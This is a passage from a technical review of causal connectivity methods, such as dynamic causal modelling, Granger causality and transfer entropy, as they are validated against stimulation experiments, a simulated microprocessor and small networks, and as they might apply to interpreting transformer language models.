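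Fales and colleagues give what they believe is the first formal proof of identifiability for a form of DCM. They simplify the standard model by replacing the four blood-flow equations with one fixed response curve. The state equation then has an exact solution for any period in which the stimuli stay the same. Let d be the number of areas and m the number of stimuli. Noise-free data determine A, every B, C and the starting activity if the following conditions hold:

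- The experiment presents stimuli in blocks, with at least d + 1 evenly spaced scans after the start of each block.
- At least m + 1 of these blocks have sufficiently different combinations of stimuli. If two stimuli always appear together, the data can reveal only their joint effect.
- In each of those blocks, the matrix of couplings has d distinct, real eigenvalues, which rules out oscillating activity.
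- Activity in each block varies in enough independent ways. If two areas always have equal activity, for instance, the data cannot separate their effects.

The response curve must also be nonzero one scan interval after neural activity begins. In the proof for a single stimulus, a block without the stimulus determines A, a block with it determines A + B, and subtracting gives B.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Friston's three-area example fails the eigenvalue condition because two of its eigenvalues are complex, but its couplings might still be identifiable. Researchers can check the first two conditions from the experiment's design. The other two concern hidden activity, so researchers cannot confirm them directly from real recordings.

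Fales and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian approximation with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many samples from the posterior itself. They tested their method (CDCM) and SPM, each on data simulated from the other's model. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value in about 95 per cent of cases.

| Model that generated the data | Method | True values inside the intervals | Mean squared error of the predicted signal |
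|---|---|---|---|
| CDCM | CDCM | 96% | 0.0061 |
| CDCM | SPM | 49% | 0.0021 |
| Standard DCM | SPM | 70% | 0.0019 |
| Standard DCM | CDCM | 75% | 0.0360 |

On data generated by the CDCM model, SPM predicted the signal more accurately than CDCM did, but SPM's intervals missed half the true parameters. Its flexible blood-flow equations could compensate for wrong couplings, so a good fit does not prove that the couplings are correct. Nor does high model evidence prove that the fit is good. CDCM's coverage fell to 75 per cent when the blood response did not follow the model's fixed curve, which the identifiability proof assumes is correct.

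SPM and CDCM gave mostly similar results on scans of 100 people who watched moving shapes. But SPM estimated that motion directly excites an area involved in social perception, while CDCM estimated that it suppresses the area, and neither method's interval included zero. An earlier study with a more complex DCM had also found suppression, but the true effect in real scans is unknown, so it isn't clear which estimate is right.

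Sampling improves the estimates within a model more than it helps to choose between models. *Inferring Trajectories of Psychotic Disorders Using Dynamic Causal Modeling* points out that sampling does not by itself solve the problem of calculating the model evidence. Wang and Qiao (2026) take a different approach in *Identifiable Signed Causal Learning via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations*. They use neural networks to learn the hidden dynamics and prove that the resulting influence map is unique under certain assumptions. One is that the researcher has chosen the right number of hidden variables, but that number is unknown in practice.

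### What remains for a transformer

DCM can be applied to systems other than brains. *Second waves, social distancing, and the spread of COVID-19 across the USA* applies it to an epidemic. But a transformer largely lacks the problem of hidden states that DCM is meant to solve. The rule that adds each layer's outputs to the residual stream already serves as the state equation, the trained weights take the place of the unknown couplings, and the text is the input. Hidden quantities return only if the researcher adds them. For instance, if the nodes are learned features, a separate model has to estimate how active each feature is.

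We would therefore learn nothing by fitting the full equations. They predict every activation exactly, so they would fit better than any simplified model, but an overseer would still not know which of their billions of terms mattered for an answer. DCM's comparison of simplified causal models could still apply here. In one model, an early MLP block might supply "Paris" and a particular head might carry it to the final position. Another model might use a different head, or let the connection strengthen only when the text calls for a city, which is the role of B in DCM.

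The risk of selecting the best of a poor set of models also carries over to artificial neural networks, and plentiful data make it worse. Suppose two equally complex models explain 10 and 11 per cent of the variation in an output. If the researcher treats their errors as independent Gaussian noise, the second gains about 0.0056 in log evidence over the first with each text. The odds in its favour are about 270 to 1 after 1,000 texts and about 10²⁴ to 1 after 10,000, even though it leaves 89 per cent of the variation unexplained.

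Searching more models would help only to a limited extent, because the modest transformer with 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers has 2⁵⁰⁷,⁹⁰⁴ possible wirings, a number with about 153,000 digits. Scoring smaller models from one full fit avoids listing them all, but the full fit still requires estimating half a million couplings. If two heads always carry the same signal, their activity also violates Fales and colleagues' last condition.

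Model comparison also cannot distinguish between the two wirings in the earlier example, where B receives its signal either from A or directly from the input. Both predict the same recordings, so if they are equally complex, their log evidence is equal and the choice between them depends on the researcher's prior. DCM can naturally include interventions, because the variable u can represent anything the experimenter does. If the researcher includes the earlier intervention on A as a condition, they can use the data to distinguish between the wirings.

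An absolute test of fit is easier to apply to a transformer than to a brain. In Poldrack's discussion, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte asked for causal models to be tested on how well they predict data not used to fit them. A researcher can run a transformer on as many new texts as needed, with or without interventions, and compare each simplified model's predictions with what the network does. When a DCM explains 20 per cent of the variance in a brain scan, much of the rest may be measurement noise. A transformer has no such noise, so whatever a simplified model fails to predict is computation that it has left out or got wrong, although several rival models may still pass the test.

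## Tests against stimulation and known sources in living brains

In the dispute over DCM, its defenders pointed to a test in epileptic rats. It is one of the few experiments that check inferred influence in a living brain against something researchers established separately, such as where a seizure starts or which neurons respond when a particular neuron is stimulated. These experiments include complications of real tissue that nobody thought to simulate. But each establishes only part of the true connectivity, and even that part can be uncertain.

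### Seizures with a known source

*Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI* (David, Guillemain and colleagues, 2008) studied rats bred to have absence seizures, in which the animal stops moving for about 20 seconds. Recordings from inside the brain had already shown that these seizures start in the part of the somatosensory cortex that serves the face. A working connectivity method should therefore identify this area as the driver.

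The researchers scanned six rats with fMRI and implanted electrodes in five others. They analysed the cortical source, the thalamus and the striatum, a deep structure that may help to control seizures. For each pair of areas, they calculated Granger causality in both directions and took the difference, first using the raw scan signals and then after estimating each area's blood response and removing its effect. The table shows the size of each difference in brackets, and the direction indicated by a separate synchronisation measure in the implanted rats.

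| Pair of areas | Raw scan signals | After correcting for blood flow | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum | Striatum leads (0.047) | Cortex leads (0.017) | Cortex leads |
| Cortex and thalamus | Neither leads (0.000) | Cortex leads (0.032) | Cortex leads |
| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum leads (0.011) | Striatum leads (0.010) | Neither leads |

When applied to the raw signals, Granger causality wrongly identified the striatum as the driver of the seizure. This happened because the blood response was slowest in the cortex, where the seizure started. Its half-width was 21 seconds there, compared with 8.5 seconds in the striatum and 7 seconds in the thalamus.

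DCM, which estimates the blood responses and the couplings together, also identified the cortex as the driver. In two of the six rats, the single best model had the striatum as the driver, but when David and colleagues pooled the models by driver, the cortex had more support in every rat. DCM was also more consistent from rat to rat than Granger causality.

Neither method could have used the timing of individual seizure spikes, because the scanner took only one image every 3 seconds. In the implanted rats, the average spike peaked in the cortex 5.5 milliseconds earlier than in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds earlier than in the striatum. DCM estimated that the cortex led by about 1.5 seconds, which matches the time a seizure takes to spread. The test therefore shows that a scan can reveal the source of a slow, strong event, but not that it can reveal the faster exchanges of ordinary brain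 activity.

The main weakness is that the study scanned only six rats and compared only three brain areas, which the researchers chose partly because enough was already known about them to judge the answer. The blood response in the cortex was also abnormally slow, so raw Granger causality may do less badly in a healthy brain. Most of the evidence for the cortical source of the seizures concerns which area fires first. The only intervention evidence David and colleagues could cite was unpublished work in which blocking activity in that part of the cortex suppressed the seizures.

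### A direction imposed by the experimenter

Young, Ruan and McNaughton (2017), in *A Critical Assessment of Directed Connectivity Estimates with Artificially Imposed Causality*, used electrical stimulation to make activity in one brain area follow activity in another. The hippocampus and the supramammillary nucleus, a small group of cells deep in the brain, both show theta, a rhythm of about 5 to 12 cycles per second. The hippocampal rhythm depends on a third area, the medial septum, and it faded when the researchers numbed the septum with a local anaesthetic. They then used each peak in the supramammillary recording to trigger an electrical pulse to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. Hippocampal activity now followed supramammillary activity through the stimulator.

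Five of the 23 rats received this treatment. The researchers recorded from one electrode site in each area and applied six directed measures, including phase transfer entropy (transfer entropy calculated from the phase of a rhythm) and a version of Granger causality. All six measures gave the imposed direction.

With two sites, however, there are only two possible directions. The Granger measure gave the same direction in all five groups of rats, including the untreated ones, in which Young and colleagues expected the hippocampus to lead. A measure that always gave this direction would also have passed the test. The Granger measure did better in a second comparison, within four rats. It showed the hippocampus leading when the animals were untreated and the supramammillary nucleus leading when the researchers imposed the rhythm. Two of the other measures did not distinguish between these conditions.

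The test went so well partly because the treatment had replaced the normal two-way influence between the areas with a single strong influence in one direction. In the untreated rats, the two areas were as closely synchronised as in the rats with the imposed rhythm, but the six measures agreed much less with one another. Feedback also reversed the Granger result in Venkatesh and Grover's communication example.

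Phase transfer entropy best matched the researchers' expectations across the five groups, but only the imposed rhythm provided ground truth. In one of the other groups, a steady train of pulses drove the hippocampus at 7.7 cycles per second, regardless of what the supramammillary nucleus was doing. The researchers expected the hippocampus to lead, and phase transfer entropy gave that direction, but three other measures gave the opposite. The two areas were barely synchronised in this group, so there may have been little influence to detect.

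A transformer's architecture already determines the direction of influence, so a measure that recovers only the direction would be useless.

### Predicting stimulation from resting activity

A more demanding test is to record a brain at rest, predict what stimulation will do, and then stimulate it. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* (Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test in two macaques, with seven sessions each. An array of 96 electrodes covered a patch of prefrontal cortex 4 millimetres square. The researchers recorded while the animals sat awake in the dark. They then sent a train of weak pulses through one electrode for 120 milliseconds and compared the spike counts at the other electrodes in the 200 milliseconds before and after.

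For the predictions they used convergent cross-mapping, which Sugihara and colleagues had developed for deterministic systems. If X drives Y in such a system, Y's history contains traces of X. The method therefore tries to reconstruct X from Y:

1. Describe Y's state at each moment by a list of its recent values.
2. Find other moments when Y's recent values were similar.
3. Use X's values at those moments to estimate X now.
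4. Score the result by the correlation between the estimated and the actual X.

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues treat a high score as evidence that X influences Y, which they call "causal flow" from X to Y. They tested whether scores were significant by comparing them with scores from artificial recordings that kept the large-scale behavior of the signals but removed the causal relation.

Stimulation had larger effects on electrodes that had significant causal flow from the stimulated electrode. Both causal flow and the effects of stimulation weakened with distance, which alone could have produced this result, but the relation remained after the researchers controlled for distance.

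In the same comparison, neither transfer entropy nor any of four versions of Granger causality gave consistently higher scores in both monkeys to the electrode pairs that stimulation affected. In a simulated network of 103 units, causal flow correlated with the effects of stimulation at 0.50 and ordinary Granger causality at 0.32. The other methods had no significant positive correlation.

Even in the simulation, the correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the effects. The simulation also suited cross-mapping, because its basic network was deterministic. The macaque result is stronger evidence because it comes from a real brain, but it rests on two animals and mainly on differences between group averages. We cannot tell from it how often a prediction about a particular pair of electrodes would be right. The baselines also do not include plain correlation, which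 matters because Nejatbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier studies that predicted some effects of stimulation in people from simple measures of resting activity.

Cross-mapping cannot distinguish the two wirings in the earlier example, because A can be reconstructed perfectly from B's values under both. The fact that a transformer is deterministic is therefore not enough to make cross-mapping a good choice.

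### When stimulation reaches too many neurons

Stimulation effects are not always reliable ground truth either. Electrical pulses activate a cluster of neurons around the electrode and can also excite passing nerve fibres, which then activate distant neurons directly. Optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light, has a similar problem when an optical fibre illuminates many of them at once.

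Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, estimated how far activation spreads from the optical fibre. Light weakens with distance, but the number of neurons at a given distance grows with the square of that distance. The current produced in each neuron also falls more slowly than the light. They calculated that total activation is therefore greater 0.5 mm from the fibre than 0.1 mm from it.

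Suppose the light activates neurons A and B, but only B drives a third neuron, C. A and B tend to fire together, so A's spikes also predict C's. In a simulation of this circuit, ordinary regression and cross-correlation both produced a false link from A to C, even though the data came from an intervention.

Their correction relies on the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. If A has just fired when the light comes on, the light cannot make it fire, but B and the other neurons still respond. If A really drives C, then C should fire less often on these trials:

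effect of A on C = (C's firing when A can fire − C's firing when A cannot) ÷ (A's firing when it can − A's firing when it cannot)

Here "firing" means the share of trials with a spike. In a hypothetical example, suppose the light makes B fire in 60 per cent of trials when B is able to fire, and never when B is refractory. If C fires in 30 per cent of trials when B is able to fire and 24 per cent when B is refractory, B's estimated effect on C is (0.30 − 0.24) ÷ 0.60 = 0.10. A has no effect on C, so C should fire equally often whether or not A is refractory, and A's estimated effect should be zero.

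Economists call a source of near-random variation like this an instrumental variable. The refractory period can serve as one only if its timing is close to random. But a neuron is more likely to have just fired when the whole network is active, and C is then more likely to fire anyway. Lepperød and colleagues therefore also subtract C's firing just before the light's effect could reach it. In the three-neuron simulation, the estimated effect of A on C was slightly negative with the first correction alone and about zero after the subtraction.

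All of this evidence comes from simulations, because the researchers knew of no recordings with both the right kind of stimulation and known connections. The method needs about a million trials to converge, which would take nearly 14 hours of continuous stimulation at the researchers' average of one flash every 50 milliseconds. It also works poorly when the light activates a large share of the neurons. Ordinary regression with the same subtraction was more accurate for inhibitory connections.

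In a transformer, a researcher can avoid this confound by changing one attention head and leaving every other head in the same layer untouched. The confound returns if the researcher removes several heads together and then tries to attribute the effect to one of them.

### Stimulating a worm one neuron at a time

Experimenters can come close to this precision in the worm *C. elegans*. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) focused a laser on a volume the size of a single neuron and tracked activity in the rest of the head with calcium imaging, a fluorescence method. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms. This covered 23,433 directed pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of those in the head.

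In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. This is a lower limit, because the test for influence was strict and many pairs passed neither that test nor a separate one for the absence of influence. The responses also include influence that travels through other neurons, so they measure effective connectivity rather than direct links.

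The worm's wiring diagram predicted these responses poorly. Randi and colleagues built a simulation from it, setting each connection's strength from the number of synapses and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression. Neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but across all pairs the simulation's predictions were worse than assuming the average response for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the stimulation data improved the predictions, but they still matched the measurements poorly.

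Part of the reason is that worm neurons also release signalling chemicals that spread outside the synapses, and no wiring diagram shows these routes. The researchers repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this release. They found 53 pairs of neurons in which one influenced the other in normal worms but not in the mutants.

This disagreement between wiring and influence does not carry over directly to a transformer, whose code specifies every path and whose weights give each path's strength and sign. The disagreement also depends partly on the simulation's assumptions. The worms were not entirely normal, since the experimenters immobilised them and genetic modifications made them much less active than wild worms.

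Randi and colleagues then used their measurements to predict spontaneous activity. They recorded other worms without stimulating them and calculated how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated. Predictions based on the measured responses matched these correlations better than either the synapse counts or the wiring-based simulation did. Influence measured by stimulation therefore helped to explain spontaneous activity, but inferring that influence from the correlations is harder.

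### Recovering the atlas from recordings alone

Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, attempted this harder inference. They used 240-second recordings, taken at four images per second, of 21 worms exposed to three sensory stimuli. After combining matching neurons from the left and right sides, they had 80 neurons and 6,320 possible directed links. They compared several observational methods with their own new one, which estimates how much a small change in one neuron's activity would shift another's later activity, without assuming a linear relation.

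The area under the ROC curve measured how well each method identified real links. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real link gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair with no link, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Score against the stimulation atlas | Score against the wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.637 | 0.581 |
| Granger causality | 0.602 | 0.548 |
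| Plain correlation | 0.596 | 0.576 |
| Cross-correlation | 0.571 | 0.568 |
| Graphical lasso | 0.533 | 0.516 |

Granger causality was barely better than plain correlation at predicting the effects of stimulation, even though correlation is the same in both directions. Kinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reproduce all of either map. It scored 0.83 on simulated data from 20 neurons with a nonlinear rule but 0.637 in real worms, which is a good reason not to rely on scores from simulations.

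The comparison may somewhat understate the methods' accuracy. The atlas comes from other worms under different conditions, and it omits some real influences, so a method that finds them is scored as wrong. The recordings, at four images per second, are also too slow to separate faster steps. Better data might raise all the scores, but nobody knows by how much.

A score of 0.602 means that most of the links on the resulting map would be false. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 pairs have a real influence, as in the atlas, and the scores of connected and unconnected pairs follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 10 per cent of the unconnected pairs would produce 94 false links and about 11 real ones. The new method would find about 13 real ones at the same threshold. Choosing pairs at random would give about 6 real links in every 100 flagged, so the methods do better than chance, but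 not nearly well enough to trust any single link.

The earlier successes came from easier questions. The test in epileptic rats involved choosing one driver from three areas, during an event strong enough to dominate the scan, and the test in treated rats involved choosing one of two directions. In the macaques, causal flow separated more affected from less affected electrodes on average. Finding the few real influences among thousands of candidates is much closer to what an overseer would need from a map of a transformer.

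Some researchers now try to avoid stimulating the brain by stimulating a model of it. Luo, Peng and colleagues, in *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain*, train an artificial neural network on brain recordings, then disturb parts of the network and measure the response. This can cover the whole human brain, which physical stimulation cannot. But the surrogate learns only from recordings, so it cannot resolve questions the recordings leave open, and its response to a disturbance may be wrong. Checking it requires real stimulation data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* reports this kind of check. The researchers stimulated the neurons of a simulated worm circuit one at a time and compared the responses with those in Randi and colleagues' atlas.

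## Tests on machines whose design is known

Researchers can check an inferred map more fully in a man-made machine than by stimulating a living brain. Engineers know what every part of a microprocessor does, and a researcher can read and change every number in an artificial neural network. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried common neuroscience methods on a chip that ran video games. Venkatesh and colleagues used small trained networks to test whether M-information flow, their measure of what a node reveals about a chosen message, predicts the effect of removing connections.

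### Granger causality on a chip

The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and other early home computers. Engineers had photographed its silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough for a simulated chip to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated 10 seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, so the recordings cover only their start-up.

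A processor executes one instruction at a time. The decoder turns each instruction into signals that switch other parts on and off. Registers hold the numbers in use, the accumulator holds the results of arithmetic, and status bits record facts such as whether the last result was zero.

Many brain recordings combine the activity of large numbers of neurons, so Jonas and Kording combined the activity of transistors in a similar way. They chose two places in the chip's decoder and one each in its status bits, registers and accumulator. At each place they added up the switching of the surrounding transistors, giving nearer ones more weight, and smoothed the total over four time steps. They then calculated conditional Granger causality between the five places from 100 trials of 1 millisecond for each game, using 20 past values.

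| Result of the analysis | Actual design |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | Correct |
| The decoder influences the registers | Correct |
| The registers influence the accumulator | Correct |
| The two parts of the decoder influence each other in Donkey Kong | Wrong, because they work independently |
| The accumulator does not influence the registers in Pitfall | Wrong, because it does |

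These examples don't give an error rate, because Jonas and Kording discuss only a few of the 20 possible directed links among the five places. The two errors may also have different causes. A clock signal synchronizes the whole chip, and none of the five recordings isolates it, so it could act as a common driver of the two decoder parts. The path from the accumulator to the registers is always there, but Granger causality can detect it only if the game's start-up code uses it often enough, which may partly explain the missing link.

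Jonas and Kording mainly object that even the correct links explain little. Registers would influence the accumulator whether the chip was adding, comparing or copying numbers.

### Scoring pairs of transistors

In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) later ran a scored test on the same chip. They forced a change in one transistor at a time and noted which others changed within half a clock cycle. Real influences were rare, occurring in about 300 of 36,000 transistor pairs in one stretch of Donkey Kong. They then tried to find these pairs from undisturbed recordings.

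The table gives averages over five stretches of Donkey Kong. Average precision is calculated by going down a method's ranked list of pairs, recording at each real link the share of pairs so far that are real, and averaging those shares.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correlation | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Mutual information | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Granger causality | 0.81 | 0.13 |
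| Estimator trained on known influences | 0.97 | 0.48 |

An area under the curve of 0.81 is easy to reach when nearly all pairs are unconnected and most of them are easy to rule out. Granger causality did no better than correlation on average precision, much as in the worm. Wang and Kording used a pairwise version, which does not condition on any other transistor, so common drivers could have created many of the false links.

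The best method was a small transformer trained on pairs whose influence Wang and Kording had already measured. It was trained only on Donkey Kong but did almost as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders. It did worse on simulated brain scans when the data differed greatly from its training data. A researcher could train a similar estimator for a language model, but would first need to intervene on many of the model's components to get training data.

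The influences also changed from moment to moment. One transistor affected a large part of the chip at one point in the game and very few transistors at two earlier points. Another had no effect on any transistor when Wang and Kording disturbed it, despite its physical connections. A single map of these influences would therefore be wrong some of the time, even if every link on it were real at some point.

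### Damaging one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording also damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. This had no effect for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

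Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call the last group "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Pitfall transistors", because each transistor helps with some simple operation that isn't specific to any game. For example, if only Pitfall's start-up code needed to carry a digit when adding two numbers, damage to the carry circuit would stop Pitfall alone. But the circuit's function would still be to carry digits, and a fourth game might need it too.

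The intervention correctly shows that Pitfall depends on the transistor in that situation, but it doesn't show what the transistor does. A harmless intervention also doesn't prove that a transistor is unnecessary, because forcing it on changes nothing if it was already on whenever it mattered.

Single lesions can also mislead in networks that nobody designed. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used simulated evolution to produce a 19-neuron network that played Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. One output neuron stood for "do nothing". Removing this neuron and all 11 of its connections barely affected the score, but removing only its connection to itself lowered the score more than any other single cut.

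That connection inhibited the neuron. Without it, input from elsewhere kept the neuron so active that the network usually took no action. Cutting that input as well restored the score. A researcher who removed only whole neurons would have concluded that this neuron hardly mattered.

Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also removed many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, its average effect on the score when added to different sets of other parts. They had to use a sample because even 19 neurons have 524,288 possible combinations. The "do nothing" neuron was the most important in the network by this measure. The ranking from single lesions had seemed trustworthy because the parts it placed highest also changed the correlations between neurons most when removed. The Shapley values were not related to these changes in correlation.

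### How good a stand-in is the chip?

Neuroscientists disagreed about what the chip study meant for brains. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain's responses vary, and other circuits can often take over when one fails, whereas a chip responds identically every time and has far less redundancy. A chip also runs whatever program someone loads, but in a brain "the software is the hardware", and learning keeps changing it. Sejnowski therefore sees no reason to expect methods for one to work on the other.

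Jonas and Kording accept that readers should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, far fewer modules and no randomness. Their argument is persuasive for size and variety but weaker for randomness, because random variation can help an observational method, as in the earlier example of two wirings.

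A transformer is like the chip in that it is deterministic on a fixed text and allows complete access. But its internal organisation came from training, and several components may do the same job, which makes it more like the brain. Software and hardware are also harder to tell apart in a transformer than in the chip. The weights contain what the model has learned, but the same weights can translate a sentence or add two numbers, depending on the text. A head that matters for only one of three test tasks could therefore be as misleading as a "Donkey Kong transistor".

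The chip study shows that a popular method can produce a poor explanation even from complete recordings, but it can't establish how often Granger causality would fail in a trained network.

### Two messages in a small network

Venkatesh and colleagues were ultimately interested in treating addiction and depression by correcting unwanted biases in the brain's reward circuit without damaging its other functions. Suitable recordings were rare, so they used trained artificial networks that made biased decisions.

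They followed two messages through each network. One was the true label, which the network was supposed to predict. The other was a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, which should not affect the prediction. Each message had two equally common values.

To estimate the information about a message, they trained a separate classifier to predict it from the activations of one or more neurons. If the classifier is wrong in a share *p* of cases, then

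information about the message ≥ 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C. A classifier predicts the attribute from B and C with 80 per cent accuracy, which gives 0.28 bits of information. Adding A raises the accuracy to 90 per cent and the information to 0.53 bits. The estimated flow at A, given B and C, is the difference, 0.25 bits. The researchers repeat this given B alone, C alone and neither, and keep the largest result.

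Each estimate depends on how good the classifier is. The two totals are lower limits, but their difference is not, so the estimated flow can be too high or too low. Adding a neuron sometimes made the classifier worse and the result negative, in which case Venkatesh and colleagues set it to zero.

The main experiment used artificial data with three input features, two of which were biased. Venkatesh and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden neurons, on the same data from different random starting weights. They estimated the flows on data they had not used for training.

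They then chose the neurons or connections with the most information about the attribute relative to the label, and gradually reduced their outgoing weights. On average, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only 2. When they instead chose those with the most information about the label relative to the attribute, accuracy fell and bias rose. In a check on census data, random choices gave results between the two. These comparisons are good evidence that the flow estimates helped to pick the right targets.

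### The relation weakens in a deeper network

Venkatesh and colleagues also removed connections one at a time to see whether removing those with larger flows had larger effects. They repeated this on census records and handwritten digits. For the census records, the label was high or low income and the attribute was sex. The digit network had to separate 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and the attribute was whether the digit was odd or even.

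The table shows the correlation between a connection's flow and the fall in accuracy or bias when that connection is removed. Each list runs from the earliest layer of connections analysed to the last.

| Data | Hidden neurons | True label and accuracy | Protected attribute and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 3 | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.47, 0.03 |
| Census | 3 | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.52, 0.18 |
| Census, more features | 6 | 0.57, 0.51, 0.04 | 0.62, 0.48, 0.10 |
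| Digits | 30 | 0.12, 0.19, 0.11, 0.02, −0.03 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.04, −0.03, −0.12 |

The highest correlation, 0.77, accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation in the effects, while the highest in the digit network, 0.19, accounts for less than 4 per cent. Even the stronger correlations may be partly due to weight size, because the flow on a connection includes the size of its weight, and removing a large weight tends to do more damage anyway.

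Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single connection is unlikely to matter much in "such a large network". The analysis covered 156 connections in the digit network and 15 in the smallest networks, far fewer than a language model has.

For the digits, the researchers also replaced the classifiers with a much faster estimate based on correlations. That estimate had reproduced the main results on the census data but gave erratic ones on the artificial data, where the label depended nonlinearly on the features. The weaker relation in the digit network could therefore come from its size, its depth, the task or the estimator, and the experiment does not separate them.

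Computing time also made the faster, correlation-based estimate hard to avoid. With the most demanding classifier, the full analysis of 100 three-neuron networks took more than 11 hours, including training. With correlations, the flow and pruning analyses took less than 2 minutes. A transformer has far more nodes in each layer to search over, so it would need even faster approximations.

The flows in the digit network still had some use. Reducing several neurons, connections or paths together again lowered bias faster than accuracy, although a similar result required reducing more of them. A measure may therefore help researchers choose a group of targets even when it gives almost no reliable information about each one.

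### What drives what, and where a message goes

Jonas and Kording used Granger causality to infer which parts of the chip drive which others. This method doesn't require knowing what the signals mean, but an arrow from the registers to the accumulator does not show what information passed between them. Venkatesh and colleagues chose a message in advance, such as a person's sex, and looked for neurons that carry information about it. Their results have a clear meaning, but the method requires data labelled with that attribute. It can also miss a component that controls whether the message gets through, as in the earlier gate example.

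The standards of success also differ. An inferred link on the chip can be checked against the known design. Nobody designed the trained networks' internal connections, so Venkatesh and colleagues judged inferred flows by the effects of pruning. If a second connection carried a copy of the message, pruning the first would have little effect, and a flow that really carried the information would be counted as a poor prediction.

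### From small networks to transformers

If the relation in the digit network is weaker because each connection has a small effect, then results for a transformer should depend on how finely a researcher divides it. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) supports this for single neurons in MLP blocks. In one model with 250,880 of these neurons, the median effect of removing one was about a quarter of the smallest change that the researchers could distinguish from rounding error. They also could not predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual effects. Removing 100 neurons together usually made the model's predictions worse, but the individual effects added up to an improvement in all 50 groups.

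Attention heads are much larger parts, and removing them can have clear effects even in big models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-70B by activation patching. Removing the top 125, or 2.44 per cent of all heads, lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. How closely a head matched human brain activity was a much poorer guide to its importance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) studied a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, and measured the effect of removing each of its 144 heads, using two separate sets of data. The two resulting rankings correlated at 0.974, so the effects of single heads were highly repeatable.

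Measures of how components interact can also predict the effect of removing a component. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scored how strongly each component in five language models interacts with later ones, then compared the scores with the damage from removing that component. The average rank correlations within layers were between 0.72 and 0.96, and the relation held at every model size. This suggests that not every such measure must fail as networks grow, but it does not validate Granger causality or M-information flow, which are different measures.

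Inference can also fail on small networks. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to close nested brackets, a task whose rules show exactly what a model must track. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open, but removing the directions the probe used barely changed the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about 1 point.

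An observational measure that took the number of open brackets as its message would have found plenty of information about it in the residual stream, yet removing that information had little effect on the final answer. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the attention head uses this information to set its attention pattern, so the small effect does not prove that the model makes no use of it.

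## Connectivity measures applied to language models

Researchers have applied connectivity measures to language models with billions of parameters, far larger than the bracket transformers or the digit network. In each study, they have to choose the nodes, the signal to record from them and what to treat as time. They also need to check the results by intervention, because nobody knows the true routes in these models in advance. Most of the results checked this way come from measures that don't indicate direction, and there has been little such testing of transfer entropy and Granger causality, which were designed to infer direction.

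### Transfer entropy between components

*Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy* (Barham, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, uses transfer entropy to map information flows between the components of a transformer. According to the abstract, the dissertation also addresses criticisms of transfer entropy and validates its use for this purpose. The abstract does not identify the criticisms or give any results, so it is not evidence that the maps are correct. Answering the XOR examples of James and colleagues would resolve only some of the concerns, because transformers pose other difficulties, such as their lack of internal noise.

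Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* sets out a recipe that uses layer order as the clock:

1. Record the activations of all components on a set of texts.
2. For each earlier component X and later component Y, estimate I(Y; X | all the other components that could influence Y).
3. Repeat the estimate on many random subsamples of the data, and keep only the links that appear in more than a chosen share of them.
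4. Test the most promising links by intervention, for example with activation patching.

The page contains no results, so this is a proposal. Its appeal is efficiency, since the same set of recordings can be used for every pair of components.

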